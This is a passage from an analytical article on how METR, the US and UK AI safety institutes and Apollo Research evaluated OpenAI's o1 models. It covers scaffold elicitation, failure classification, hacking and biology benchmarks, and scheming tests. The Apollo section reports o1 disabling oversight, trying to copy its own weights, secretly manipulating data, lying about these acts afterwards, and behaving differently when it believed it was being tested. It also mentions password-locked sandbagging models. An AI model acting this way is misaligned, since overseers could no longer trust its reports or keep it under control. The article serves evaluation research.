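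The adapted agent also needs more computing than the simple agent, because each action takes a round of advice, several proposals and a rating instead of one proposal. But the rater never sees the right answer, so anyone using the model for real work could use the same method. This makes it a fair test of what people could get from the model if they are willing to pay for the extra computing.

With the adapted scaffold, o1-preview performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in METR's baseline scaffold. METR's main finding, that o1-preview and o1-mini did not exceed the best public model, therefore already includes the gains from adapting the scaffold. Without those gains, METR would have found o1-preview plainly worse.

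METR also tried the changes on other models, where the effects were smaller and mixed. The basic scaffold had probably been hiding abilities that o1-preview in particular had, since a scaffold that improved any model would have raised the other models' scores by a similar amount. The smaller effects also make the comparison with Claude fairer than it looks, because Claude would not necessarily have done much better in the new scaffold.

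One of METR's evaluators later wrote that only a few days of human effort had substantially improved o1-preview's performance as an agent. This is encouraging for the method but casts doubt on the score, because nobody knows how much a few more days would have raised it.

METR believed its results "underestimate the capabilities" that people could get from o1-preview and o1-mini with more computing power at the time of use or small amounts of fine-tuning. After looking at the remaining failures, it judged that only a small proportion reflected fundamental limits of o1-preview, which is a stronger claim than the usual caution that a test might have missed something.

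### Seven AI research tasks

METR also gave the adapted o1-preview agent seven tasks meant to capture some of the hardest parts of current AI research. The agent made non-trivial progress on two of them.

Beth Barnes, METR's founder, described a task of this type in the talk *METR Updates & Research Directions*. The agent has to build a masked language model, which fills in missing words, without using division or exponentiation. Standard designs use both, most obviously to turn raw scores into probabilities. The restriction is meant to stop a model from reciting a textbook solution while keeping the problem close to what researchers do. METR collected about 44 days of work by human experts on its research tasks to compare with the agents' results.

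On the seven tasks, o1-preview scored somewhat below the best public model, but slow API speeds made the comparison imprecise. Agents have limited time on these tasks, so slower replies from the model leave them fewer chances to run experiments and learn from the results. Slow replies probably hurt an agent that asks for advice before every action more than a simple one. Under METR's guidelines, such delays count as infrastructure bugs when a task depends on real time, and testers should fix them or discount the failures they cause. The research scores are therefore weak evidence that o1-preview was worse than Claude at AI research, though they do show that it could make some progress.

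Scores also depended on how an agent spent its time. In one approach that Barnes described in *METR Updates & Research Directions*, METR split an eight-hour run into 16 separate 30-minute attempts and kept the best result. Scores improved a lot, and the updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet benefited more than the original. Without the split, the two versions scored about the same, so a tester who used only long runs would have seen little sign that the newer model was better.

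Barnes was unsure whether keeping the best of 16 attempts gave a fair picture of real work or was a form of cheating. It requires a reliable way to score the attempts, and most real tasks have no clear measure of success. Real tasks often can't be restarted either. For example, an agent that has sent a bad email can't take it back. The rater in METR's adapted scaffold mostly avoids this problem because it chooses among possible actions before the agent takes any of them.

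### o1 and the two-hour level

METR's tests of o1, which used a checkpoint earlier than the released model, showed the same pattern with higher scores. In the simple scaffold, o1 scored slightly below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which roughly matched people who had an hour for each task. METR then adapted the scaffold to choose among six options at each step. The score rose to about the level of people who had two hours per attempt, according to OpenAI, and passed Claude's score in the baseline scaffold.

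A slight adaptation of the agent raised o1's score, measured in human time, from a little under one hour to about two. A reader who saw only the first result would have concluded that o1 was no better than a model already available to the public.

The comparison with Claude is less reliable than the comparison with people. METR adapted the scaffold for o1 but ran Claude in the ordinary one, so part of o1's lead may come from that adaptation. METR had checked how its changes for o1-preview affected other models, but OpenAI's December card mentions no such check for o1. The card also doesn't specify which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet METR used, and Anthropic had by then released two models under that name.

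METR did not consider the two-hour result a good upper bound because its first efforts on the scaffold had produced a large gain, many of the remaining failures still looked fixable, and it lacked training information. It also cited o1's success on a task that it had never seen a public model solve. The task came from a family called env_scientist, in which the agent has to work out the hidden rules of a complex environment by observing it and running experiments.

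o1's success on this task is informative, even though one success barely changes an average over dozens of tasks, because the task can't be passed by knowing a fact or following a standard recipe. o1 passed it despite its trouble calling tools properly, so it probably has more ability than its average score suggests.

### How METR sorts failures

The claim that many of o1's failures were fixable depends on how METR classifies failures. Its March 2024 guidelines describe three classes and how to treat each one.

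| Class | What it covers | Examples | What the tester does in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Faults unrelated to the model's underlying ability, which a little training, some scaffold work or a bug fix would remove on almost any task | The model refuses on ethical grounds; it submits an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left; the scaffold cuts off the instructions | Fixes the fault and reruns the task, patches it by hand and continues, or counts the run as a success |
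| Real | Limits with no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea; it can't make use of information from earlier in the task | Leaves the failure in the score |
| Tradeoff | Faults that are easy to fix on one task, where the same fix may do harm on another | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Treats it as spurious, or tries to fix it on practice tasks and leaves what remains |

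Under the guidelines, the tester does most of the repair work on practice tasks to avoid tuning the agent to the final test. The final test begins only after the tester has fixed or patched every spurious failure in the practice set and worked on the main causes of failure, or at least the five most important.

Deciding whether a failure is spurious or real takes judgment. METR gives three signs that a failure caused by the model's habits is spurious: an attentive person with no special expertise could spot and correct it, GPT-4 could learn to recognise examples of it with high accuracy, and the model errs in the same direction each time. For example, always assuming that a task must be easier than it looks is a bad habit that training could remove, whereas sometimes overestimating and sometimes underestimating how much of its budget a plan will use is a real weakness in the model's judgment.

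If the agent's browser fails to display part of a web page and the repair would be a special rule for that one site, METR treats the failure as the agent's underperformance, even though it looks like an ordinary bug. A scaffold full of such rules would do well on the test and badly everywhere else.

The spurious class is still very wide. It includes failures where a model does half the job and suggests that someone else finish it, waits for approval from a person who isn't there, or lacks today's date. In March 2024, METR acknowledged that it had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method or confirmed by experiment that the classes were natural groups. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

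METR's *autonomy evals guide* warns that sorting failures this way can also push a score too high, if testers wrongly treat some failures as spurious. Successes can be spurious too, when a scoring bug accepts a wrong answer or the model has memorised the solution. The guidelines make it harder to throw out a success than a failure. After a suspicious success, a tester may alter the task and rerun it only if there is a clear bug, or if people who repeat the task now find it significantly easier than in the original baseline. A high score alone is not enough evidence that the model had memorised the answer.

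This tilt is deliberate. A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to want low scores on dangerous abilities, and could easily get them if it had discretion over which runs to discard. For the same reason, METR suggested, but did not firmly require, trying the whole procedure on a "password-locked" model, which is trained to act less capable unless the prompt contains a password. A good procedure would produce the same score with or without the password.

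### The 70% estimate for o1

After adapting the scaffold, METR estimated that about 70% of o1's remaining failures were probably spurious. The elicitation was unfinished by METR's own guidelines, under which testers should repair such failures, patch them or count them as successes. METR's two-hour figure still counted them as failures. Testers should also do at least basic fine-tuning, which METR apparently did not do, and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR could hardly have declared that for o1, since it had just named several promising ways to do so.

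Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, called METR's evaluation "rather scary" and argued that removing even some of the spurious failures would be a big leap in performance. He added that if unfamiliar tool formats caused these failures, they would be very easy to fix.

The METR evaluator who had described the work on o1-preview agreed that o1 was very capable and that its capabilities were hard to bound, but disagreed about how easy the failures would be to fix. The evaluator replied that METR's criteria for "spurious" failures were rather broad and covered many problems that small changes to the scaffold would not solve. In earlier models, about half of the spurious failures had been fixable with little effort. The evaluator added that new scaffolds had substantially improved o1-preview's coding since its release, and personally expected comparable gains for o1.

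The guidelines define spurious failures as easy to remove, which seems to contradict the reply. Fine-tuning probably explains much of the difference. The guidelines allow a small amount of extra training, which is the natural way to fix a habit such as giving up early. A tester who can only change prompts and software has to work around the habit, which may take much longer or fail altogether. A failure can therefore be spurious, in that it reveals little about the model's ability, and still be too hard for METR to fix in the time it had.

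To see how much this matters, suppose an agent makes 100 attempts and succeeds in 40 of them. In this example, the 70% and the one-half come from METR, and the other numbers are invented.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 − 40 | 60 |
| Spurious failures | 70% of 60 | 42 |
| Spurious failures that are easy to fix | Half of 42 | 21 |
| Most successes possible after the easy fixes | 40 + 21 | 61 |
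| Most successes possible after fixing every spurious failure | 40 + 42 | 82 |

The same estimate of 70% is compatible with a score of 61 or 82, depending on how much work someone puts into fixing the spurious failures. The gain also depends on the agent's starting score. An agent that already succeeded in 80 of 100 attempts would have only 14 spurious failures to fix.

Both totals are right only if every repaired run would succeed, and many wouldn't. A run stops at the first fault serious enough to end it, so any later faults go unseen. An agent that calls a tool wrongly in the third minute never reaches the difficult reasoning that the task requires in the fortieth, and it might still fail there if the tool call were fixed.

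A rough correction is to assume that repaired runs would succeed as often as runs without spurious failures. In the example, 40 of those 58 runs succeeded, or about 69%. At that rate, the easy fixes would add 14 or 15 successes instead of 21, for a total of about 54, and fixing everything would add 29, for a total of 69. Even these totals may be too high, because long and difficult tasks give an agent more chances to run into problems with its tools, and the repaired runs would then involve harder tasks than average.

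The figure of 82 is not an upper bound on the model either, because it leaves the other 18 failures unfixed. Those include tradeoffs that a better scaffold might resolve and limits that METR classed as real only because it saw no obvious fix. METR acknowledges in its guidelines that a second team trying a hundred different strategies might find one that produces a large gain within a week. It doesn't ask the first team to rule that out, but it recommends having another team try.

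## What the US and UK institutes' o1 report measured and left unmeasured

Unlike METR, the US and UK institutes did not estimate how many of o1's failures were fixable. But they published task-by-task success rates for most of their tests, so readers can check several of their caveats with simple arithmetic. The institutes compared o1 with GPT-4o, o1-preview, and the June and October 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST described o1's performance as largely on par with these models, apart from some extra ability in cryptography.

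### The agent and its repairs

Both institutes ran the models as ReAct agents, a common design in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. By their description, the software sends the model the task, a description of the tools and a record of every step so far, and the model replies with its next action. On some tasks, where a real user could easily tell whether an answer was right, the agent could continue after a wrong one. This design is much simpler than METR's adapted scaffold, because the model proposes one action at a time and no second model checks it.

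The institutes added simple ways to recover from o1's tool-calling and formatting faults, but they don't claim to have removed every fault. For example, if the model puts a file's name in the wrong field, an agent with this kind of recovery can send back an error message and let the model try again, though this uses up a turn.

A leftover fault of this kind would lower some scores much more than others. If a model can reliably solve a task but a random formatting error ruins 30% of its runs, its pass@1 score is 70%. Its pass@10 score stays at nearly 100%, because the chance that the error ruins all ten runs is about six in a million.

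The institutes' main scores for hacking and software were these:

| Test | Measure | o1 | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AISI: Cybench, 40 hacking challenges | Pass@10 | 45% | 35% (new Sonnet and o1-preview) |
| UK AISI: hacking, technical non-expert level | Pass@10 | 79% | 90% (new Sonnet) |
| UK AISI: hacking, apprentice level | Pass@10 | 36% or 46% | 46% (new Sonnet) |
| US AISI: MLAgentBench, improving machine-learning models | Average score | 48% | 49% (new Sonnet and o1-preview) |
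| UK AISI: software engineering | Pass@1 | 50% | 67% (new Sonnet) |
| UK AISI: machine learning | Pass@1 | 2% | 2% (new Sonnet) |
| UK AISI: general reasoning | Pass@1 | 57% | 58% (o1-preview) |

### Hacking

Cybench is a public benchmark from Stanford University. Its 40 challenges come from professional-level "capture the flag" competitions, in which contestants break into a system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. US AISI gave each model ten attempts at each challenge, and an attempt failed if the agent did not submit the flag within 100 messages.

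o1 solved 18 challenges at least once, while new Sonnet and o1-preview solved 14 each. It solved everything that any other model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them did. Compared with new Sonnet alone, o1 gained four challenges and lost none. If the two models were equally good, all four would go o1's way one time in 16, so the lead is suggestive but could be luck. The three extra challenges also differ a lot in how firmly o1 had mastered them. It solved one in all ten attempts, another in three and the last in only one.

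The repairs to the agent seem to have worked well on Cybench. o1 solved 13 challenges in all ten attempts and solved none of the others five to nine times. If a random fault had been ruining one run in 20, about 40% of the challenges that o1 could otherwise solve every time would have shown at least one failure. But 12 of those 13 challenges were fairly quick (the first human team had solved each within 42 minutes), so the result doesn't show how often faults ended longer runs. No model solved a challenge that had taken the first human team more than 75 minutes.

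UK AISI used its own set of 47 challenges, 15 public and 32 private, and its experts rated the skill each one required. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer with little security knowledge, while an "apprentice" has one to three years of professional security experience. At the technical non-expert level, o1 solved 79% of the tasks and new Sonnet solved 90%. o1 failed every task at apprentice level or above that required planning and carrying out a multi-step attack, but UK AISI had too few suitable tasks to draw strong conclusions.

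The institutes give two different figures for o1's overall apprentice score. Their summary of findings gives 46%, the same as new Sonnet, while their detailed results and NIST's summary give 36%. With 13 tasks at that level, 46% means six tasks, but no whole number of tasks gives 36%. Five out of 14 tasks would give 36%, and UK AISI had counted 14 apprentice tasks in its report on new Sonnet a month earlier. The 36% could also be a copying error, since o1's separate scores for discovering vulnerabilities were also 79% and 36%. The lower figure appears in more places and is probably the intended one. The difference is little more than one task, and o1 doesn't beat new Sonnet on either figure.

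### What ten attempts can show

The institutes used pass@10 because a hacker can usually tell when an attack has failed and try again. If a model has probability *p* of solving a task on each independent attempt, it fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Pass@k is the average of this probability of success over all the tasks (*More Bang for the Buck*, 2026).

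o1's average pass@1 on Cybench was 34.5%. If it had had that chance on every challenge, its pass@10 would have been 1 − 0.655^10, or about 98.5%, which is 39 of the 40 challenges. It actually solved 18, so its chances must have been very uneven. The individual results confirm this: o1 solved 13 challenges every time, 5 between one and four times, and 22 never. (These results average 35.5%, a point more than the institutes' own summary figure, but the pattern is the same.) Ten attempts therefore raised o1's score by only about ten points over one attempt.

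It is tempting to conclude that o1 couldn't do the other 22 challenges. Ten failures are weaker evidence than they look, though. A model with a 26% chance per attempt still fails ten times running about 5% of the time, so at the usual 95% confidence level ten failures rule out only chances above about 26%. Smaller chances easily go unnoticed:

| True chance of success per attempt | Chance that all ten attempts fail | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
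|---|---|---|
| 26% | 5% | Nearly 100% |
| 10% | 35% | Nearly 100% |
| 5% | 60% | 99% |
| 1% | 90% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 10% |

In UK AISI's tests, o1 failed all ten attempts at a task called "my first pwnie", rated at the lower of the two skill levels, while the old and new versions of Sonnet each solved it once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail ten attempts in a row about a third of the time, so this result is very poor evidence that o1 was worse at the task than Sonnet.

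o1 failed all 220 attempts at the 22 unsolved Cybench challenges, so its chance of success can't have been near the 26% limit on all of them. If the chance was the same for each challenge, it was probably below about 1.4% per attempt. This bound is rough because it covers only challenges chosen because o1 failed them. But even a tiny chance matters if an attacker can make many attempts. If o1 had a 1% chance on each of the 22, it would still fail all 220 attempts about 11% of the time, so the results are consistent with that chance. With 100 attempts at each challenge, it would be expected to solve about 14 more, raising its score from 45% to about 80%. If its chance was zero on all 22, more attempts would leave its score at 45%.

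*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why it is hard to choose between these two cases. When scores improve with more attempts according to a power law, the rate of improvement depends on how many tasks have a success rate just above zero. Ten attempts reveal little about such tasks, because a model with a 1% chance of solving a task on each attempt will fail all ten about 90% of the time. A power law drawn through o1's scores for one and ten attempts would put its score for 100 attempts at about 54%, but an estimate based on two points is little better than a guess.

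All these estimates also assume the same agent, and a better one could raise the chance of success on each attempt.

### The 100-message cap

The cap on messages also limited each attempt. When US AISI and UK AISI tested new Sonnet on Cybench in their November report, cutting the cap from 100 messages to 50 lowered its success rate by less than 1%, so longer runs would probably have helped it little. But o1 kept solving challenges late in its runs, after the other models had mostly levelled off. The UK institute's *More compute, more capability* (2026) treats a score as a lower bound if the model's success rate is still rising when the test stops.

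How much o1 would have gained is less clear. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) reports that older models mostly plateaued quickly because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes. Later models make better use of long runs. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt, and all ten were still improving at the limit. The oldest was OpenAI's o3, released four months after o1. o1's late successes suggest that it already had some ability to benefit from long runs, but the Cybench results can't show how much.

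### Biology

US AISI tested biology with LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research tasks, such as interpreting DNA sequences and correcting laboratory protocols. The institute used 1,166 questions from five of the benchmark's eight sets and compared the models with PhD-level experts. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings, so the published biology evidence comes only from US AISI's LAB-Bench results.

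In the main test, o1 matched the experts only at interpreting tables from research papers. The experts could use software for questions about DNA and protein sequences and about cloning (combining pieces of DNA), so US AISI gave the models a Python interpreter with biology packages for both sets. With these tools, o1 did much better on the sequence questions and came close to the experts, but it improved only slightly on cloning.

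US AISI then ran each of the 33 cloning questions 20 times and took the most frequent answer. With this vote, o1 performed at about the experts' level. Unlike pass@10, a vote doesn't require anyone to know which answer is right. It works when the model chooses the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. Suppose a model picks the right option 40% of the time and each of three wrong options 20%. It would get most single tries wrong, but the right option would usually win a vote over 20 tries.

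o1's result on cloning therefore went from below expert level to roughly equal to it without any change to the model, just by using about 20 times as much computing. The small number of questions makes this less certain, since each is worth three percentage points. US AISI did not try the same vote on the 600 sequence questions because of the cost. It would have taken 12,000 runs per model, compared with 660 for cloning.

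The multiple-choice format probably inflated some scores. US AISI rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so the models had to supply their own answers, and o1 generally did worse. Some of its wrong answers were very close, such as a length of 380 where the answer key had 379. In multiple choice, an answer that close can be enough to identify the right option.

LAB-Bench tests ordinary research skills, so these scores are also hard to turn into an estimate of danger. US AISI was uncertain how o1's abilities would translate into real-world risk, and it recommended studies in which people do laboratory work with and without a model's help.

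### Software and AI development

In MLAgentBench, an agent has to improve a machine-learning model, for instance by making it classify photographs of sea creatures more accurately. US AISI scored the starting point as 0% and the best human result as 100%. It required the agent to work for at least 25 messages or 30 minutes of tool use before submitting, which guards against a model giving up early. It left out four of the original 13 tasks because they had little or no starter code and would have required a lot of setup time. The institutes say nine tasks remained, but their results omit one on predicting house prices, and o1's 48% average covers only the eight listed.

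With one attempt per task, o1 was level with new Sonnet and o1-preview. When US AISI took the best of ten attempts, o1's average rose to 81%, ahead of o1-preview at 78% and new Sonnet at 73%. The best-of-ten scores are slightly too high because US AISI used the same data to choose and score the best attempt. They still show how much o1's results varied between attempts, and a company using o1 to improve its models could likewise keep the best result.

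UK AISI's suite shows a similar difference between one attempt and ten. It covered software engineering, machine learning and general reasoning. The institutes refer to 14 challenges, but their tables list 16 families of tasks, and more than half of these came from METR. On the tasks that take a human expert less than an hour, o1 did worse than o1-preview and new Sonnet with one attempt but slightly better than both when the agent had several:

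| Model | Average pass@1, tasks under an hour | Average pass@10, tasks under an hour |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 55% | 84% |
| o1-preview | 60% | 80% |
| New Sonnet | 58% | 81% |

(For one set of web research questions, UK AISI ran only three attempts and included the result in the pass@10 average.)

The results are consistent with intermittent tool-calling faults holding o1 back. The strongest example is Bugged Tools, a set of tasks in which the agent must use tools that may be faulty and report any that are. o1 succeeded in 24% of single attempts, against 73% for o1-preview and 72% for new Sonnet. These tasks account for about 7 of the 17 points by which o1 trailed new Sonnet in software engineering. But o1 may also have been bad at noticing broken tools, which would be a real weakness, and the scores alone can't separate the two explanations.

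o1 did better in other places. It led on all three levels of the web research questions, and with 44% on the middle level it was well ahead of o1-preview's 33%. On the longest task, which takes a human expert about six hours and involves writing a fast program to remove duplicates from a dataset, every model failed every attempt.

UK AISI had developed the agent for this suite by testing it on new Sonnet and GPT-4o. It fixed serious errors but did not otherwise tune the agent to improve performance. This probably put o1 at a disadvantage, because o1 had faults that the other two models did not. The institutes called o1's results on this suite fairly strong despite the known problems.

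### The limits the institutes stated

The institutes spent much less on each task than hiring a person to do it would have cost. They warned that this could understate what the models can do compared with people, because a real user could spend more on longer runs, more attempts or a better agent. They also gave each model the same number of attempts and messages, whatever it cost to run, so the results can't show which model achieves the most for a given budget.

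UK AISI tried only one type of agent on its hacking tasks and did not specialise it for individual ones. The error bars do not account for this. The institutes give o1's Cybench score as 45% with a standard error of 8 percentage points, which reflects how the score might vary with a different selection of challenges. A different agent could shift the score by a similar amount. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), two weeks of work on an agent for a later model raised its success rate on hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. AISI's best agent also needed only about 13% as many tokens as an unoptimised one to reach a success rate of 25%, so a fixed token budget is even more limiting for a weak agent.

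AISI found that simple agents lagged furthest behind the best agents from outside developers in late 2024, when the institutes tested o1. It measured this gap on SWE-bench, a public test of software engineering, where the better agents raised the average success rate by almost 40%.

The hacking tasks covered lower skill levels much better than higher ones. Few required the skill of a practitioner with three to ten years of experience, only two required that of an expert, and none required that of a government's hackers. A model that fails both expert tasks could still solve up to 78% of all such tasks, at 95% confidence. UK AISI did not test social engineering (tricking people into giving access) or knowledge of critical infrastructure, and it had only two tasks on malicious code.

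UK AISI inferred one of o1's abilities without testing it directly. It had found that o1-preview could warn a user when a technique might set off security alerts and advise on avoiding them. It thought o1 could probably do the same, because o1 had done better on the automated network tasks.

Harder tests also soon became necessary because the existing ones were too easy to show where newer models would start to fail. By 2026, UK AISI had found that in its suite of separate hacking challenges, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks, which take a person up to 12 hours.

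UK AISI's main conclusion about hacking was that limited time and other constraints left it "not able to provide an assessment of the ceiling of capabilities for o1". It thought more time for elicitation, and for experts to probe the model by hand, would have revealed more. The two institutes also warned readers not to treat the results as showing whether any AI system was safe or appropriate to release.

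### Which caveats were particular to o1

Some of these warnings are standard wording. US AISI and UK AISI had published a similar joint report on new Sonnet in November 2024, and comparing the two helps show which problems were specific to o1.

| Caveat or test | New Sonnet, November 2024 | o1, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Limited access, and users will probably find better techniques | Yes | Yes |
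| Spending well below the cost of human work | Yes | Yes |
| Results don't show whether a model is safe to release | Yes | Yes |
| Only one type of agent in UK AISI's hacking tests | Yes | Yes |
| Faults in the model's own tool calls | No | Yes |
| Second full run after repairs | No | Yes |
| UK AISI unable to assess the model's ceiling in hacking | Not stated | Yes |
| Experts helping the model with hacking tasks it had failed | Yes | No |
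| Tests of safeguards against misuse | Yes | No |

The technical problems that the institutes reported with new Sonnet were mostly in their own software, such as a Python tool that timed out, and they could fix these directly. With o1, they had to work around a fault in the model. The institutes had also tuned their November agents specifically for Sonnet's two versions, to avoid underestimating the model they were testing. If much of that tuning carried over to December, it gave Sonnet another advantage over o1.

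The lack of expert probing was a loss, because probing can help explain why a model failed. In November, UK AISI staff gave new Sonnet hints and corrections on hacking tasks it had failed. One task, "My Place", required exploiting three vulnerabilities. Sonnet consistently found two of them, but could not exploit the central cryptographic vulnerability even with extra hints. A failure that persists despite help is much better evidence of a real limit than repeated unaided failures. o1's clearest advantage on Cybench was in cryptography, so "My Place" would have been an obvious task to probe it with.

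New Sonnet's own scores also changed between the two reports. They rose from 36% to 46% at apprentice level and from 32.5% to 35% on Cybench, but fell from 57% to 49% on MLAgentBench. The loss of the house-price task doesn't explain the fall, because the November score would have been slightly higher without it. In December, US AISI also allowed 100 messages per attempt instead of 60, but cut the maximum time for running tools from ten hours to two, which could hurt an agent that needs to train models. The eight-point change in a month was larger than the one-point gap between New Sonnet and o1 on the same benchmark.

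## What Apollo Research could conclude about scheming

METR and the two government institutes measured how well a model could do a task. Apollo Research was looking for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers or users do not share, so it also had to consider whether a model would try. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024), written largely by Apollo staff, sets three conditions for scheming. The model's goals must differ from the ones its developers intended, the model must hide its goals, and it must follow a plan of several steps. A model that openly refuses an order is therefore not scheming, and neither is one that gives a false answer by mistake.

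Apollo had defined scheming slightly differently for GPT-4o and o1-preview, as gaming oversight to achieve a goal, for instance by cheating in an evaluation.

### Ability and tendency

Balesni and colleagues break the risk down into a product of three probabilities:

P(unacceptable outcome from scheming) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(it causes an unacceptable outcome, if it schemes)

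The lower-bound argument holds for the ability to scheme. If a model schemes competently even once, it can scheme at least that well, and better elicitation could only reveal greater ability. A model that never schemes in a test may still be able to scheme.

The argument doesn't work for the tendency to scheme. How often a model schemes depends on the situation, so the rate in a test is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the rate in ordinary use. Suppose a researcher tells drivers to reach the airport on time no matter what, and 19% of them break the speed limit. The experiment proves that those drivers can speed, but it is very weak evidence of how many of them speed on the way to work. A test can also underestimate the rate, since drivers slow down when they spot a police car.

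### GPT-4o and o1-preview on 14 tasks

In the first two rounds, Apollo tested for ingredients of scheming. A model that schemes needs to know what it is and what its own situation allows, and it needs what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. Apollo used the same 14 tasks each time, apparently counting a set of 33 short scenarios as one task. These are the grades that OpenAI published:

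| Ability | Type of test | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of itself | Questions | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
| Reasoning about others' beliefs | Questions | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Using knowledge of itself | Agent tasks | Weak | Weak | Moderate |
| Using or creating false beliefs in others | Agent tasks | Weak | Weak | Moderate |
| Following developers' wishes only under oversight | Simple agent scenarios | Weak | Weak | Moderate |

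The grades are coarse. A model earned a "strong" grade by passing at least half of a section's tasks at the hard level, a "moderate" grade by doing so at the medium level, and a "weak" grade by doing so at the easy level. The section on using self-knowledge had five tasks, so a model needed to pass three, and one clumsy tool call could lower its grade.

Apollo ran the agent tasks with basic agents and, in OpenAI's words, "modest capability elicitation effort". METR had substantially improved o1-preview's results by working on the scaffold, so Apollo's agent grades for that model are probably too low. GPT-4o reasoned well about other people's beliefs when it only had to answer questions, but poorly when it had to act on that reasoning. It may have lacked the applied skill, or here too the basic agent may have limited its performance.

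Even with basic agents, o1-preview did better than GPT-4o on every kind of agent task. When it appeared to be under test, it sometimes chose the option its developers wanted, and explained that it had to be deployed before it could work towards its own goal. An earlier version with less safety training looked for signs of oversight before acting. Apollo concluded that o1-preview could do simple "in-context" scheming, in which the model gets both its goal and the conflict with its developers from the material it is given. Scheming of this kind tends to be visible in what the model writes.

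### o1 in scenarios built to invite scheming

For the finished o1, Apollo tested scheming itself. It gave the model a goal, told it in strong terms to pursue that goal above everything else, and let it discover during the task that its developers or users wanted something different. The model could adopt their goal, openly pursue its own, or pursue its own in secret. Apollo built the scenarios so that secrecy would work best. It also ran them with the goal but without the strong wording. OpenAI reports these rates:

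| Behaviour | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | o1 without the strong wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled what it took to be its oversight | 0% | 4% | 5% | 1% or less |
| Tried to copy what it took to be its own weights | 0% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Secretly manipulated data | 0% | 26% | 19% | 6% |

o1 did these things about as often as o1-preview. The larger change was in what happened afterwards, when Apollo asked the model about its action. After disabling oversight, o1-preview never gave a deceptive answer, while o1 did so 98% of the time. After manipulating data, the rates were 71% and 99%. Without the strong wording, o1 still answered deceptively in 95% of the cases in which it had manipulated data.

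Some of these percentages come from very few cases. Without the strong wording, o1 disabled oversight so rarely that its 80% rate of deceptive answers afterward could come from as few as five cases. It copied its supposed weights in 2% of runs and answered deceptively in 100% of those. If Apollo ran that test 300 times, there were about six such cases, and six out of six is compatible with a true rate as low as 61%. The figures on data manipulation are more reliable because o1 manipulated data much more often.

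TIME's *New Tests Reveal AI Capacity for Deception*, an article about Apollo's full paper, *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, reports that o1 confessed about 20% of the time, somewhat more often than in OpenAI's account. The two sources may count different things, since OpenAI's figures appear to come from a single follow-up question.

OpenAI also reports that in 37% of scenarios, o1 followed its developers' goals when it believed they were evaluating it and switched to its own goals under minimal oversight. The card lists this figure among the results of tests without the strong wording, but it appears to be a separate result placed there by mistake, so it is safer not to treat it as evidence of how o1 behaves without pressure.

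### What o1's reasoning summaries can show

Apollo obtained short summaries in place of o1's hidden chain of thought. The rates at which o1 disabled oversight and altered data don't depend on these summaries, because the actions were recorded. But the same action can be scheming or a mistake, and an account of the model's reasoning helps tell which it was.

A summary of a model's reasoning can be good evidence that an action was deliberate, such as when the model writes that it will change a ranking without mentioning it and then does so. A summary with no sign of scheming is much weaker evidence that there was none, because the model may have left out the reasoning that mattered. Summaries also can't show how often o1 considered scheming and decided against it. OpenAI stresses that it isn't clear whether the summaries faithfully represent the model's underlying reasoning.

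Full access to the model's reasoning would have helped but not solved the problem. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which a hint often led models to change their answers, but the models acknowledged the hint in their written reasoning only 20 to 30% of the time. A summary of that reasoning is even further removed from whatever produced the answer.

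Asking for summaries can also affect the behaviour being tested. o1 could see its earlier summaries at each new step, so a summary about hiding something might have prompted the denial that followed. But OpenAI reports that in most cases o1 kept up the deception even without summaries in its context, so Apollo's method does not fully explain the denials.

### Why Apollo thought catastrophe unlikely

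Apollo reached a reassuring judgement each time, with a caveat for both o1 models:

| Model | Apollo's judgement | Caveat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming | Basic agents, modest elicitation |
| o1-preview | Not capable of scheming that leads to catastrophic harm, in Apollo's subjective view | Tests not designed to rule this out definitively |
| o1 | Scheming unlikely to lead to catastrophe, because its skills as an agent seemed insufficient | Tests not designed to assess this risk directly |

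Apollo based its reassurance about GPT-4o on the model's weak results in tests of the abilities that scheming requires. By December it had seen o1 scheme, so it argued instead that o1 was too poor an agent to do great damage.

That is a claim about an upper bound, and METR had declined to give one for o1's abilities as an agent. Balesni and colleagues say such a claim requires tests that cover every relevant ability and resemble real use, and elicitation that brings the model close to its best possible performance. They think this elicitation probably requires the best available scaffolding, repeated rounds of finding and fixing the model's mistakes, and fine-tuning where possible. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that Apollo's tests of o1 came close to meeting these requirements. Apollo's judgement may well have been right, but it was an informed opinion, and Apollo labelled it as subjective.

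Apollo also recommended monitoring the chain of thought for scheming when models work as agents in high-stakes settings, such as automated AI research. It gave this advice for both o1-preview and o1, partly to have monitoring ready for more capable models.

### The dispute over goal instructions

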